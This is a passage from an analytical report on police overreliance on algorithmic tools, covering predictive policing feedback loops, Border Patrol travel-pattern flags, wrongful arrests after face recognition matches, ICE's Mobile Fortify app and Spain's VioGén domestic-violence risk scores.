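The police used the scores to help choose people for visits that were meant to connect them with social services. But anyone who was visited could face harsher charges if later arrested. Commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution, and from March 2015 officers wrote it into arrest reports.

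Many of those who used the scores did not understand them. About 16% of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was in a gang. The only training material for commanders described an earlier version of the model. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so officers could be using scores more than two years old.

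These conditions favour overreliance, but the inspector general did not measure how often a score changed what an officer did. The police abandoned the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it.

### How patrols can confirm a prediction

Arrests counted towards later scores, so an officer who arrested someone because of a high score could raise that score further. This feedback loop is easier to analyse with places than with people. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents past crimes as coloured balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. The colour of the ball drawn determines which district police patrol, and finding a crime there adds another ball of that colour.

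1. Districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and an officer who spends a day in either has a 50% chance of finding an offence. By chance, the records show six past crimes in A and four in B.
2. The department has one officer and chooses the district at random, in proportion to the records. The officer goes to A with a probability of 60% and to B with a probability of 40%.
3. A crime enters the records only if the officer is there to find it. The chance of a new record is 30% in A (0.6 × 0.5) and 20% in B (0.4 × 0.5).
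4. On average, then, 60% of the new records come from A, the same share as before. Nothing in the data pulls the patrols back towards an equal split.

At first the split varies by luck, since one more recorded crime makes A's share either six or seven out of eleven. Each further record moves it less, and eventually it settles. In this example A's final share follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, so A ends up with more than half of the patrols about 75% of the time. The split ends within five percentage points of equality only about one time in five. If the records had started at 600 and 400, luck would matter much less, and A's final share would almost certainly be between 55% and 65%.

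If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If A starts with six records and B with four, A has 60% of the existing records but produces only 57.7% of the new ones. This happens at every later split, so A's share keeps shrinking until B receives all the patrols. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have given B about 52% of them.

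Ensign and colleagues propose to correct this by discarding some records of the crimes that patrols discover. If police spend 90% of their time in a district, the department discards 90% of the records from there. In the example with equal crime, it would keep 40% of the records from A and 60% of those from B. The chance of adding a record is then 12% in each district (0.3 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.6), and the split moves towards equality. The correction assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. If they search more people per hour in A, A's crime will still be overrepresented in the records.

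Most departments also record crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues note that these reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. Under their formula, however, the remaining error can be small. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report crime at its true rate, district A in the 10% and 11% example ends up with 46.4% of patrols instead of its fair share of 47.6%. The runaway result therefore applies mainly to offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession.

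The condition about true reporting is hard to meet. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of American crime surveys from 1973 to 2005, which found that victims reported only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and that non-white victims were less likely to report. He also cites an estimate that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police beat a man named Frank Jude.

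### A simulation in Oakland and a trial in Los Angeles

In 2016, William Isaac and the statistician Kristian Lum tested for this problem using police data from Oakland, California. They rebuilt the published algorithm of PredPol, whose software marks small areas of a city for patrol, and ran it on recorded drug crimes. For comparison, they used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use was spread across the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. The software would have repeatedly sent police to those areas, subjecting Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

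Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would discover 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. The algorithm gave steadily higher odds that crime was concentrated in the places it had already chosen. No officers took part, so the simulation shows what would happen if police followed the software and found more crime as a result, but not whether they would.

PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked, that her study used drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. She wrote that the argument applies to any police records that miss more crime in some areas than in others. That is a fair defence of the general point, but the size of the distortion could be very different for burglary, which victims often report.

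*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, describes a field trial of an algorithm that used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps of 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. Each day's map came at random from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which.

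The racial composition of arrests did not change significantly. Among Black, Latino and white arrestees, about 86% were Black or Latino on the analysts' days and 87% on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm drew the boxes, but it also chose places with more crime. Relative to the number of crimes, arrests were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

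The trial is better evidence of what the software did in those divisions than a simulation is, but it compared the software with human analysts. If the analysts' maps already sent police to the wrong places, an equally biased algorithm would show no effect. The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same streets, so crimes recorded on one kind of day could influence the maps on the other. The trial also did not count stops or searches, although arrests make up only 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public.

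The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible because the two studies used data on different kinds of crime. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses personal information or data on arrests or discretionary crimes. Chicago's list used arrest data and personal information.

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) later analysed PredPol's actual predictions. The software was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer white residents. The reporters could not determine how officers had responded to the predictions.

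### The Border Patrol's suspicious drivers

The US Border Patrol now uses software to single out cars by their movements. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a network of cameras that reads licence plates far into the interior of the country. An algorithm flags vehicles by where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Agents can then ask local police to stop a flagged car. The police find a traffic violation to justify the stop and don't mention the tip, a practice officers call a "whisper" stop.

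In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Gutierrez Lugo was delivering packages for a small trucking company. A search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him and dropped their attempt to seize the cash and the vehicle. His employer spent about $20,000 to clear him and recover the trailer.

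In 2022, sheriff's deputies near San Antonio held another driver, Alek Schott, for more than an hour after a tip about his overnight business trip. They searched his car and found nothing. It is unclear whether software or an agent first picked him out. The deputy who stopped him testified that federal agents watch travel patterns and "have a lot of toys", which suggests he knew little about how they had chosen the car. A local officer in this position cannot easily recognise a bad tip, so the agents who send it are responsible for checking it.

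Nobody outside the agency knows how often the flags are wrong. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. An official from another sector knew of no successful seizure that relied on travel patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, the deputy said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency, says a strict policy framework and constitutional protections govern the programme.

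Jake Laperruque, a fellow at the publication Tech Policy Press, sees such stops as part of a wider change. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026), he uses "synthetic suspicion" for cases in which AI creates the justification for police actions. He fears that such suspicion will replace evidence and human review. His examples include stops based on people's financial activity and, in the most dangerous cases, arrests based on face recognition.

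Laperruque's best evidence of deference outside face recognition is an ICE officer's testimony about ELITE, a Palantir program that maps possible deportation targets and rates how likely each is to be at an address. The officer said that an ELITE lead had prompted a raid in Oregon, and that he did not know what data the program's recommendations were based on. The testimony shows that an officer acted on an output he could not assess, but not that the output was wrong or that he ignored evidence against it. Laperruque also does not compare the software with what it replaced. Border Patrol agents used to stop cars on hunches about smugglers' routes, and those hunches may have been no more accurate.

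### Can a flag justify a stop?

American police can stop someone on suspicion of a crime only if they can state specific facts that point to that person. A computer record can supply such a fact. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld a stop after a licence plate check showed that the truck owner's driving licence had been revoked, since the officer had no reason to think that someone else was driving. A flag that only labels someone "suspicious" does not supply such a fact, because it gives a conclusion without the facts behind it.

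Those facts might be enough if the officer knows them. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the Court allowed a Border Patrol agent to combine several innocent-looking details, including the use of a back road that smugglers took to avoid a checkpoint. By that reasoning, a flag could lead an agent to facts that together justify a stop. An overnight trip to a town near the border is a much weaker basis for a stop, because many people make such trips for ordinary reasons.

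When a crime is rare, most of a program's flags can be wrong even if it seldom flags innocent people. Suppose one driver in 1,000 on a road is smuggling, and the software flags 80% of smugglers and 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 drivers, it flags 80 smugglers and 999 innocent people, so about 93% of its flags are wrong. A judge who heard only that the software clears 99% of innocent drivers could easily overestimate the chance that a flagged driver is smuggling.

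Police can usually avoid the question. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a real traffic violation justifies a stop whatever the officer's motive, and as the deputy in Schott's case testified, the Texas traffic code offers "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". But *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) forbids officers to prolong a traffic stop to investigate something else unless they have separate grounds for suspicion. Officers who held a driver for an hour over a minor violation would therefore need such grounds, and the flag might be all they have.

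A court can examine that reason only if it learns about the flag. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had tried to keep the programme out of police reports and court documents, and had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing its details. Schott's lawyers learned how deputies and agents exchanged tips partly by recovering messages the deputy had deleted from his phone. Schott's lawsuit was still pending in November 2025, when Democratic members of Congress also began to question whether the programme was legal, as Tau and Burke (2025) reported in *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program*.

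## Arrests and immigration stops based on face recognition

A detective with a face recognition match has a name and can find out where that person was on the day of the crime, whereas a local officer who stops a car flagged by software has little to check. In most of the publicly known wrongful arrests that followed a match in the United States, police could have cleared the suspect this way but did not check. These arrests are some of the clearest examples of overreliance outside the laboratory, though nobody knows how common such overreliance is, because police seldom disclose their searches. Immigration agents now scan faces on the street. According to a member of Congress, ICE officials have said that agents may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts the result.

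### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police arrested Robert Williams for the theft in January 2020, outside his home and in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. He had been nowhere near the shop. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, says in its summary *Williams v. City of Detroit* that this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face recognition match.

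Detroit police had sent a blurry still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police. The state's software returned hundreds of photographs of possible matches. A trained examiner compared them with the still by eye and chose the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that she later testified she "loved his facial hair growth pattern".

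The examiner used her own judgment to pick one face from a long list, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. But the software had filled that list with people who resembled the thief, and people are poor at telling apart unfamiliar faces that look alike. An examiner who expects the offender to be on such a list will probably find a face that seems to match, even if the offender is not there.

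The Michigan State Police say they rely on investigators to corroborate these leads. Investigators in Detroit put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a theft-prevention contractor for Shinola. The contractor had not been in the shop that day and knew about the theft only from the same poor footage, so could only repeat the comparison that the software and the examiner had already made. The result looked like a witness's identification but added no new information about who had been in the shop.

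A magistrate still had to approve the arrest. According to the ACLU, the detective's warrant application left out facts that would have shown that the search and the line-up were both unreliable. The examiner had left corroboration to the detective, who relied on the contractor, and the magistrate saw only the detective's account. The ACLU adds that Detroit had no face recognition policy at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks.

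Williams sued in 2021, and Detroit settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt new rules. Police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a line-up that directly follows one. They also may not hold a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence already links the suspect to the crime, according to the ACLU of Michigan. The restrictions on line-ups matter most, because if the rules had only required some evidence besides the match, police could have cited the contractor's identification of Williams.

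The city also agreed to train officers and to review its cases from 2017 to 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that the police must notify a prosecutor if the review finds an arrest made without independent evidence. A court can enforce the settlement for four years. Before the settlement, Detroit police had wrongly arrested two more people after false matches, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, and all three people arrested were Black.

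### How often the top candidate is wrong

A face recognition search can produce many wrong names even if the software is good at comparing faces. In a hypothetical example, police run 1,000 searches. The offender's photograph is in the database in 400 of them, and the software ranks it first in 360 of those 400 (90%). If every search must return a name, the other 640 names are wrong, so the top candidate is the offender in only 36% of all searches. Of the 640 errors, 600 occur because the offender is not in the database and the software can only return whoever looks most similar.

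Police can reduce these errors by setting a threshold. The software gives each candidate a similarity score and returns no name if the best score is below the threshold. The next table adds two hypothetical thresholds. The moderate one keeps 90% of the right names and 10% of the wrong ones, and the strict one keeps 70% of the right names and 1.25% of the wrong ones.

| Illustrative results of 1,000 searches | No threshold | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold |
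|---|---|---|---|
| Right name returned | 360 | 324 | 252 |
| Wrong name returned | 640 | 64 | 8 |
| No name returned | 0 | 612 | 740 |
| Share of names that are right | 36% | 84% | 97% |

The strict threshold removes nearly all the wrong names, but it also removes 108 offenders whom the software had ranked first. With real surveillance footage it could remove more, because a blurry or partly hidden face tends to score low even against a photograph of the right person. Detectives with no other leads may therefore prefer a weak candidate to none. This is reasonable if they treat the name as a lead, since a 36% chance of having the right person is worth investigating. But a force that arrested every top candidate would arrest the wrong person nearly twice as often as the right one.

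A line-up can then make a weak lead seem strong. Suppose witnesses pick the offender from a line-up 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If those rates applied to the software's candidate, an identification would raise the chance that he is the offender from 36% to 77%. But the software chose him because he looks like the offender. If that resemblance leads witnesses to pick an innocent candidate 50% of the time, an identification raises the chance only to 40%. A court that treats the line-up as independent evidence will greatly overestimate what it proves.

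Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police who use such a line-up may in effect trick the witness. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after such a line-up.

### Arrests without independent evidence

The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. The other 23 included 15 departments in 12 states that had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

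The figure of 15 out of 23 is a count of departments, and a department could be among the 15 with very few such arrests, so it does not mean that two-thirds of arrests after a match lacked other evidence. Departments that keep and release detailed records may also differ from those that do not. The Post's quotations from police files are more direct evidence of deference to the software. One officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another wrote that police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief.

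The case of Christopher Gatlin shows how a face recognition match can affect the rest of an investigation. Two men beat a security guard on a railway platform near St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. After months without a suspect, a detective ran a face recognition search on a still of a man whose hood and surgical mask hid part of his face. The software returned several possible matches, and the detective built a case against one of them, Gatlin, who had no apparent link to the scene.

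In August 2021 police showed the guard six photographs and recorded the session. He put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and indicated another man. The detectives did not immediately accept his choice. After the guard brought Gatlin's picture back, one detective encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap. The guard then chose Gatlin, and the detective had him sign the photograph. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge barred prosecutors from using the identification, and they dropped the case the next month. The lead detective agreed in court that the procedure was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

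The detectives had contrary evidence and steered the witness away from it. This resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, but trust in the software may not have been the cause. The judge thought one detective had been overzealous in trying to solve the crime. A detective eager for an arrest might have done the same with a name from an informer.

Other police forces ignored readily available evidence that they had the wrong person. Michael Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for carjacking. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery in 2019 without waiting for the results of DNA and fingerprint tests, which pointed to another man.

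A computer's ranking can also sway experts who compare fingerprints. The Post cites a 2012 study by a neuroscientist at University College London in which examiners given computer-generated lists of possible matches were more likely to declare a wrong match if the print was near the top. Detectives who compare faces usually have less training and may be at least as susceptible.

### The known cases

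Yu and Wessler's list, from spring 2026, contains 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested because of a false match. It omits two others in news reports, so the public total is at least 16 if both count. One is Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024. The other is Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail in Miami that year over a forged cheque for $36,000. The software had correctly identified Vernau in the bank's video, so a more accurate matcher would not have helped him. The bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer, since Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500 the same day. Checking the time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake.

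At least three of the arrests took place in 2025. In April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they were looking for. Angela Lipps was arrested in Tennessee in July, and Orlando police arrested Beau Burgess in August. Lipps has since sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports her allegation that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest and had no corroborating evidence. If she proves this, it would answer Vagle's open question about how much checking took place. In June 2026, Robert Dillon, another man on the list, sued over his 2024 arrest, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone"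 AI facial recognition* (2026).

The fourteenth name on the list is Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the fraudster to a national group of police and private investigators. A recipient ran a face recognition search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case.

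Detectives in those two counties may not have known that they were relying on software. A weak lead from a stranger's search had reached them as another force's suspect, which sounds like the result of an investigation. They could still have checked where the woman lived and whether she had travelled, but police in all three counties relied on the lead and their own impression that the two faces looked alike.

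In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, let Osorio's lawsuit against a Florence detective go ahead. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often shields American officials from such claims. The court has not yet decided whether the detective relied on the match alone. If other courts adopt the ruling, the risk of personal liability will give officers a reason to check a match before acting on it.

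The Post had already found four people whom Florence police arrested after a match without independent corroboration. One of them pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor told the Post that officers must be free to use common sense. Osorio was arrested even though, according to his complaint, the department's own policy is to treat matches only as leads.

### Three sources of racial disparity

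Seven of the eight wrongly arrested people in the Post's investigation were Black, and Vernau was white. On the ACLU's longer list, at least eight of the 14 are Black, including the New York man, whom Vagle describes as African American. Yu and Wessler note that more cases involving white people have recently become known, including that of Kimberlee Williams. With so few cases, and no record of whom police searched for, these counts cannot show whether the disparity comes from the database, the matching software or the officers.

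Police mug shot databases contain people whom the police have arrested. The St. Louis database holds more than 250,000 mug shots, and Gatlin was in it because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped. If police arrest Black residents more often, more innocent Black people will be in the database and can be falsely matched, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Benjamin makes the same objection to other uses of police records. Driving licence databases should be less skewed because they cover far more of the population, but a licence photograph led police to Robert Williams.

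Face recognition software can also make more errors for some groups than for others. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests this software, found that some programs were up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as white men. The largest gaps appeared in one-to-one tests, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, so they do not translate directly into errors in a database search. How much error rates differ between groups depends heavily on which program a police force buys. By 2024, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, most programs still made more errors for people of colour, women and the elderly, but the most accurate ones showed very small differences in NIST's latest tests.

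Selective adherence could add to the disparity if officers accepted doubtful matches more readily for Black suspects, but these cases do not establish that they do. To test this, researchers would need records of the matches officers rejected, which police rarely keep. The closest evidence from real decisions is Albright's finding that Kentucky judges more often overrode lenient recommendations for Black defendants.

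The three effects multiply. Suppose, hypothetically, that innocent Black residents are twice as likely as white residents to be in the database, 1.5 times as likely to be falsely matched if they are in it, and 1.5 times as likely to be arrested after a false match. They would then be 4.5 times as likely to be wrongfully arrested. Software with equal false match rates for both groups would reduce that ratio only to three, so NIST's encouraging results are not enough to determine whether police use of face recognition is fair.

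### What police gain from the technology

Police credit face recognition with helping to solve difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Agents in that investigation also collected phone location data and social media posts, and prosecutors won more than 1,200 convictions. Investigators used other evidence to confirm the names that face recognition searches produced, as police policies say they should.

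*Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, summarises the Post's findings on wrongful arrests as showing that face recognition "doesn’t arrest people, police do". Most of the cases support this, since an alibi check would have prevented the arrest whatever the software returned. But a police force can foresee that hurried detectives will treat a plausible match as an identification. Although the software performs almost perfectly on clear photographs in the laboratory, the Post found no independent test of it on the poor images police often use, with officers choosing from a list of possible matches.

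Supporters could also point out that mistaken identifications were common before the software existed. The National Registry of Exonerations, an academic project, has recorded 986 exonerations since 1989 in which a mistaken witness contributed to the conviction, more than a quarter of all those it lists. A face recognition search could prevent some of these errors if it gives detectives a better suspect than a witness's memory would, as long as they do not then ask the witness to confirm the result.

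Nobody can weigh the benefits against the harm, because there is no national count of searches, crimes solved or wrongful arrests. Clearview AI, a leading supplier, has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools. The 16 known wrongful arrests would amount to one for every 625 searches if American police had run 10,000, and one for every 62,500 if they had run a million. The real number is probably higher than 16, since only seven states have a law that explicitly requires police or prosecutors to disclose a search. Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, a summary of the Post's project, reports that police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly evaded local bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

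### Mobile Fortify

An immigration agent on the street may have only minutes to check a match, whereas a detective may have weeks. Since May 2025, agents of ICE and of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they encounter. According to *Mobile Fortify*, the app's entry in DHS's inventory of AI systems, the agent photographs a person's face and the app sends the picture to CBP, where matching software compares it with government records and returns possible matches with biographical details. CBP's supplier is the technology company NEC. If the face search finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints for a search of the government's main biometric database.

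User manuals obtained by 404 Media, a technology news site, show that the app links records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states. After a match, agents can see immigration judges' decisions, including any deportation order, according to a guide by the advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026). People cannot refuse a scan. The government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even if they match no record or show a US citizen.

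An agent who relies on the app to establish someone's immigration status needs the search to find the right person's record and that record to be correct and up to date. A correct match could still mislead an agent if, for example, the record did not show that an immigrant had since become a citizen. An agent can check both the match and the record against a passport or birth certificate.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, according to the news site Common Dreams. He said the officials had also indicated that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. This is one politician's report of a private briefing, and it does not establish whether ICE has a written policy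 or how often agents act this way.

If Thompson's account is accurate, ICE has given its agents permission to over-rely on the app. An agent holding a valid birth certificate has contrary evidence that a careful user would weigh. Patriot crews in 2003 also followed a procedure that gave priority to the system's classification, but they had about a minute to decide and no document to examine.

The reported position also conflicts with other government policy. In November 2025 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and more than 20 other organisations wrote to the department's privacy officer. They quoted a 2023 departmental directive that agencies may not use a face recognition identification as the "sole basis" for enforcement, and asked whether it was still in force. They also pointed out that CBP, which developed the app, does not consider a match definitive and checks identity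 documents when there is a problem with the match.

During a 2025 raid in Oregon, agents scanned a woman they had detained, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports this from a CBP official's testimony. The case shows that a match is not definitive, but the app's error rate can't be estimated from one case. EPIC's letter also mentions a US citizen whom ICE judged deportable after "biometric confirmation of his identity". The news report it cites dates from April 2025, a month before the app came into use, so the confirmation must have come from some other biometric check.

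YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026) reports more than 100,000 scans by January 2026 but gives no source. At that scale, even a low error rate would affect many people. If half of 100,000 scans were of citizens and the app wrongly matched one in 1,000 of those to a deportable person, it would mark 50 citizens for arrest.

Those people might have had no established way to contest the result. In January 2026, eight months after agents began using Mobile Fortify, the department's inventory rated the app high-impact but listed its testing, operator training and appeal process as still in progress. Federal rules gave agencies until 3 April to bring high-impact systems up to minimum standards or stop using them. The department did not update its inventory until July, by which time it had filled in most of the missing entries for such systems. FedScoop's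 *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) does not make clear whether Mobile Fortify met the deadline. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes how the department has avoided these requirements for several other tools by arguing that a human reviews the output.

The app's racial effects depend on whom agents choose to scan as well as on the software. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe its use in Minnesota in early 2026, when thousands of federal agents took part in an operation that led to about 4,000 arrests. They argue that agents profiled residents by race and went to places they assumed immigrants used. If so, people of colour would account for most of the false matches even if the software were equally accurate for every group.

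Opponents have not stopped ICE from using Mobile Fortify. In September 2025, and again in a later letter published by Senator Markey's office, Democratic senators demanded that ICE stop using the app. Just Futures Law's guide cites a complaint that the Illinois attorney general filed in January 2026. The Kentucky ruling on uncorroborated matches concerned a criminal arrest by a local detective, so it does not settle what immigration agents may do. In December 2026, YAC News still described Mobile Fortify as an app that people cannot refuse.

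The government is extending the technology to local police. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that more than a thousand agencies could receive it, and *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some officers already had access by June. Mobile Identify, a related app that CBP launched for local police in 2025, gives officers even less to assess. After a scan, it tells the officer either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An officer who receives only that instruction cannot compare two photographs or notice that the name is wrong.

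## Spain's police score for the danger of domestic violence

Spanish police use a score to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by her partner or former partner. If the score is too low and the officer accepts it, she doesn't get the protection she needs. This is an error of omission, unlike the arrest of an innocent person after a false face recognition match. Officers reportedly accept about 95% of the scores, and men have killed dozens of women whom the software had rated at its lowest risk levels. Neither fact shows that officers rely on the software too much, or that they would do better without it.

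### From a questionnaire to a level of protection

The Interior Ministry launched the system, VioGén, in July 2007. By January 2025, police had used it to make more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), the order that sets out the current rules.

When a woman reports violence, an officer questions her and fills in a form. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms, describes the 2019 form, on which officers marked 35 indicators as present or absent, including weapons, death threats and extreme jealousy. The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into a risk level. On the previous form, totals could run from 0 to 77. A total of 9.4 or less counted as "no apreciado", meaning that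 the software had detected no particular risk. A total above 9.4 meant low risk, above 21.9 medium, above 34.7 high and above 45.3 extreme.

The developers wanted the first threshold to miss few women who would be attacked again, and most serious cases to reach at least the medium level. They also fitted the share of women at each level to the resources available for protection. Eticas concludes that funding cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of protection, but the ministry says the thresholds do not change while the system is in use. Still, a "low" rating has never meant that a woman is safe, and it partly reflects how many women the police have the resources to monitor.

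The 2025 rules have four levels, and each one adds to the measures of the level below.

| Level | Main measures police must take | Next assessment if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home, work and children's school; an escort to court if there may be danger | Within 30 days |
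| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

The step from low to medium risk matters most, because at medium the police begin to watch over the woman instead of mainly advising her. In 2021, when the scale still had five levels, 87% of active cases were at the lowest two.

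### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

An officer can raise the computed level based on signs that the form's indicators do not cover, but nobody can lower it. Both Eticas and *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (AlgorithmWatch) trace the 95% acceptance rate to a 2014 study, so the figure originally described a much older form. Spanish officials gave the New York Times about the same number a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's republication of the Times investigation.

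Eticas takes the 95% acceptance rate as evidence that VioGén is in practice an automated system. Officers can raise a score but not lower it, which makes this rate even harder to interpret than most. If an officer judging 1,000 women without the software would place 50 of them higher than it does, 150 lower and 800 at the same level, the records would show 950 accepted scores, although the officer disagreed with 200. American judges can depart from a score in either direction, so their override rates are not comparable with VioGén's.

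The rule against lowering a score does protect women from some officers. Eticas interviewed a migrant woman whom police in one city had turned away, telling her to go back to her country. Officers in another city assessed her, and the software gave her a high score. If the first officers had assessed her and got the same score, they could not have lowered it. But officers decide which indicators to mark as present, so an officer who disbelieves a woman can record fewer of them and then "accept" a low score.

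The rule also gives no one a reason to question a low score. Raising it commits the force to patrols and more frequent reviews, which an overworked unit may want to avoid. Eticas cites a 2020 study suggesting that officers relied more on the computed level when the pandemic increased their workload. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which considers VioGén likely to count as "high-risk" under European law, describes the power to raise scores as a remedy for errors in the questionnaire, but it can correct those errors only if officers use it.

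The rule therefore limits the harm an officer can do by overriding the software, but it doesn't reduce deference to low scores, and it makes that deference harder to see in the records. Police could measure the deference by asking officers to record their own rating before they see the software's. They could then protect the woman at whichever level is higher. The records would show how often officers abandoned a higher rating after seeing the software's, and no woman would receive less protection than she does now.

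### Deaths after a low score

The New York Times found that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women (56%) had a negligible or low score. These two lowest levels made up a much larger share of all active cases, between 87% and 94% depending on the year from 2015 to 2021. If the levels were unrelated to danger, about 85 to 92 of the 98 women would have had one of these scores. On these figures, women at medium or above were killed at least five times as often as the others, even though they had more protection.

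The true ratio could be smaller. Active cases include many women whose risk level police have lowered since their first report, while some of the killings may have come soon after that report. If 30% of women were at medium or above when the killings happened, the ratio would be just under two. The score would still separate women by danger to some degree, and most of the deaths would still be among the large group with low scores.

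The same reasoning applies to a recent complaint from Madrid's regional government, which wants the ministry to review its questionnaires because three of the last four women killed in the region since October 2025 were at the low level. If the levels had the same shares as in 2021, a score with no predictive value would have put three or four of these women at the low level, and a good score could easily have done the same.

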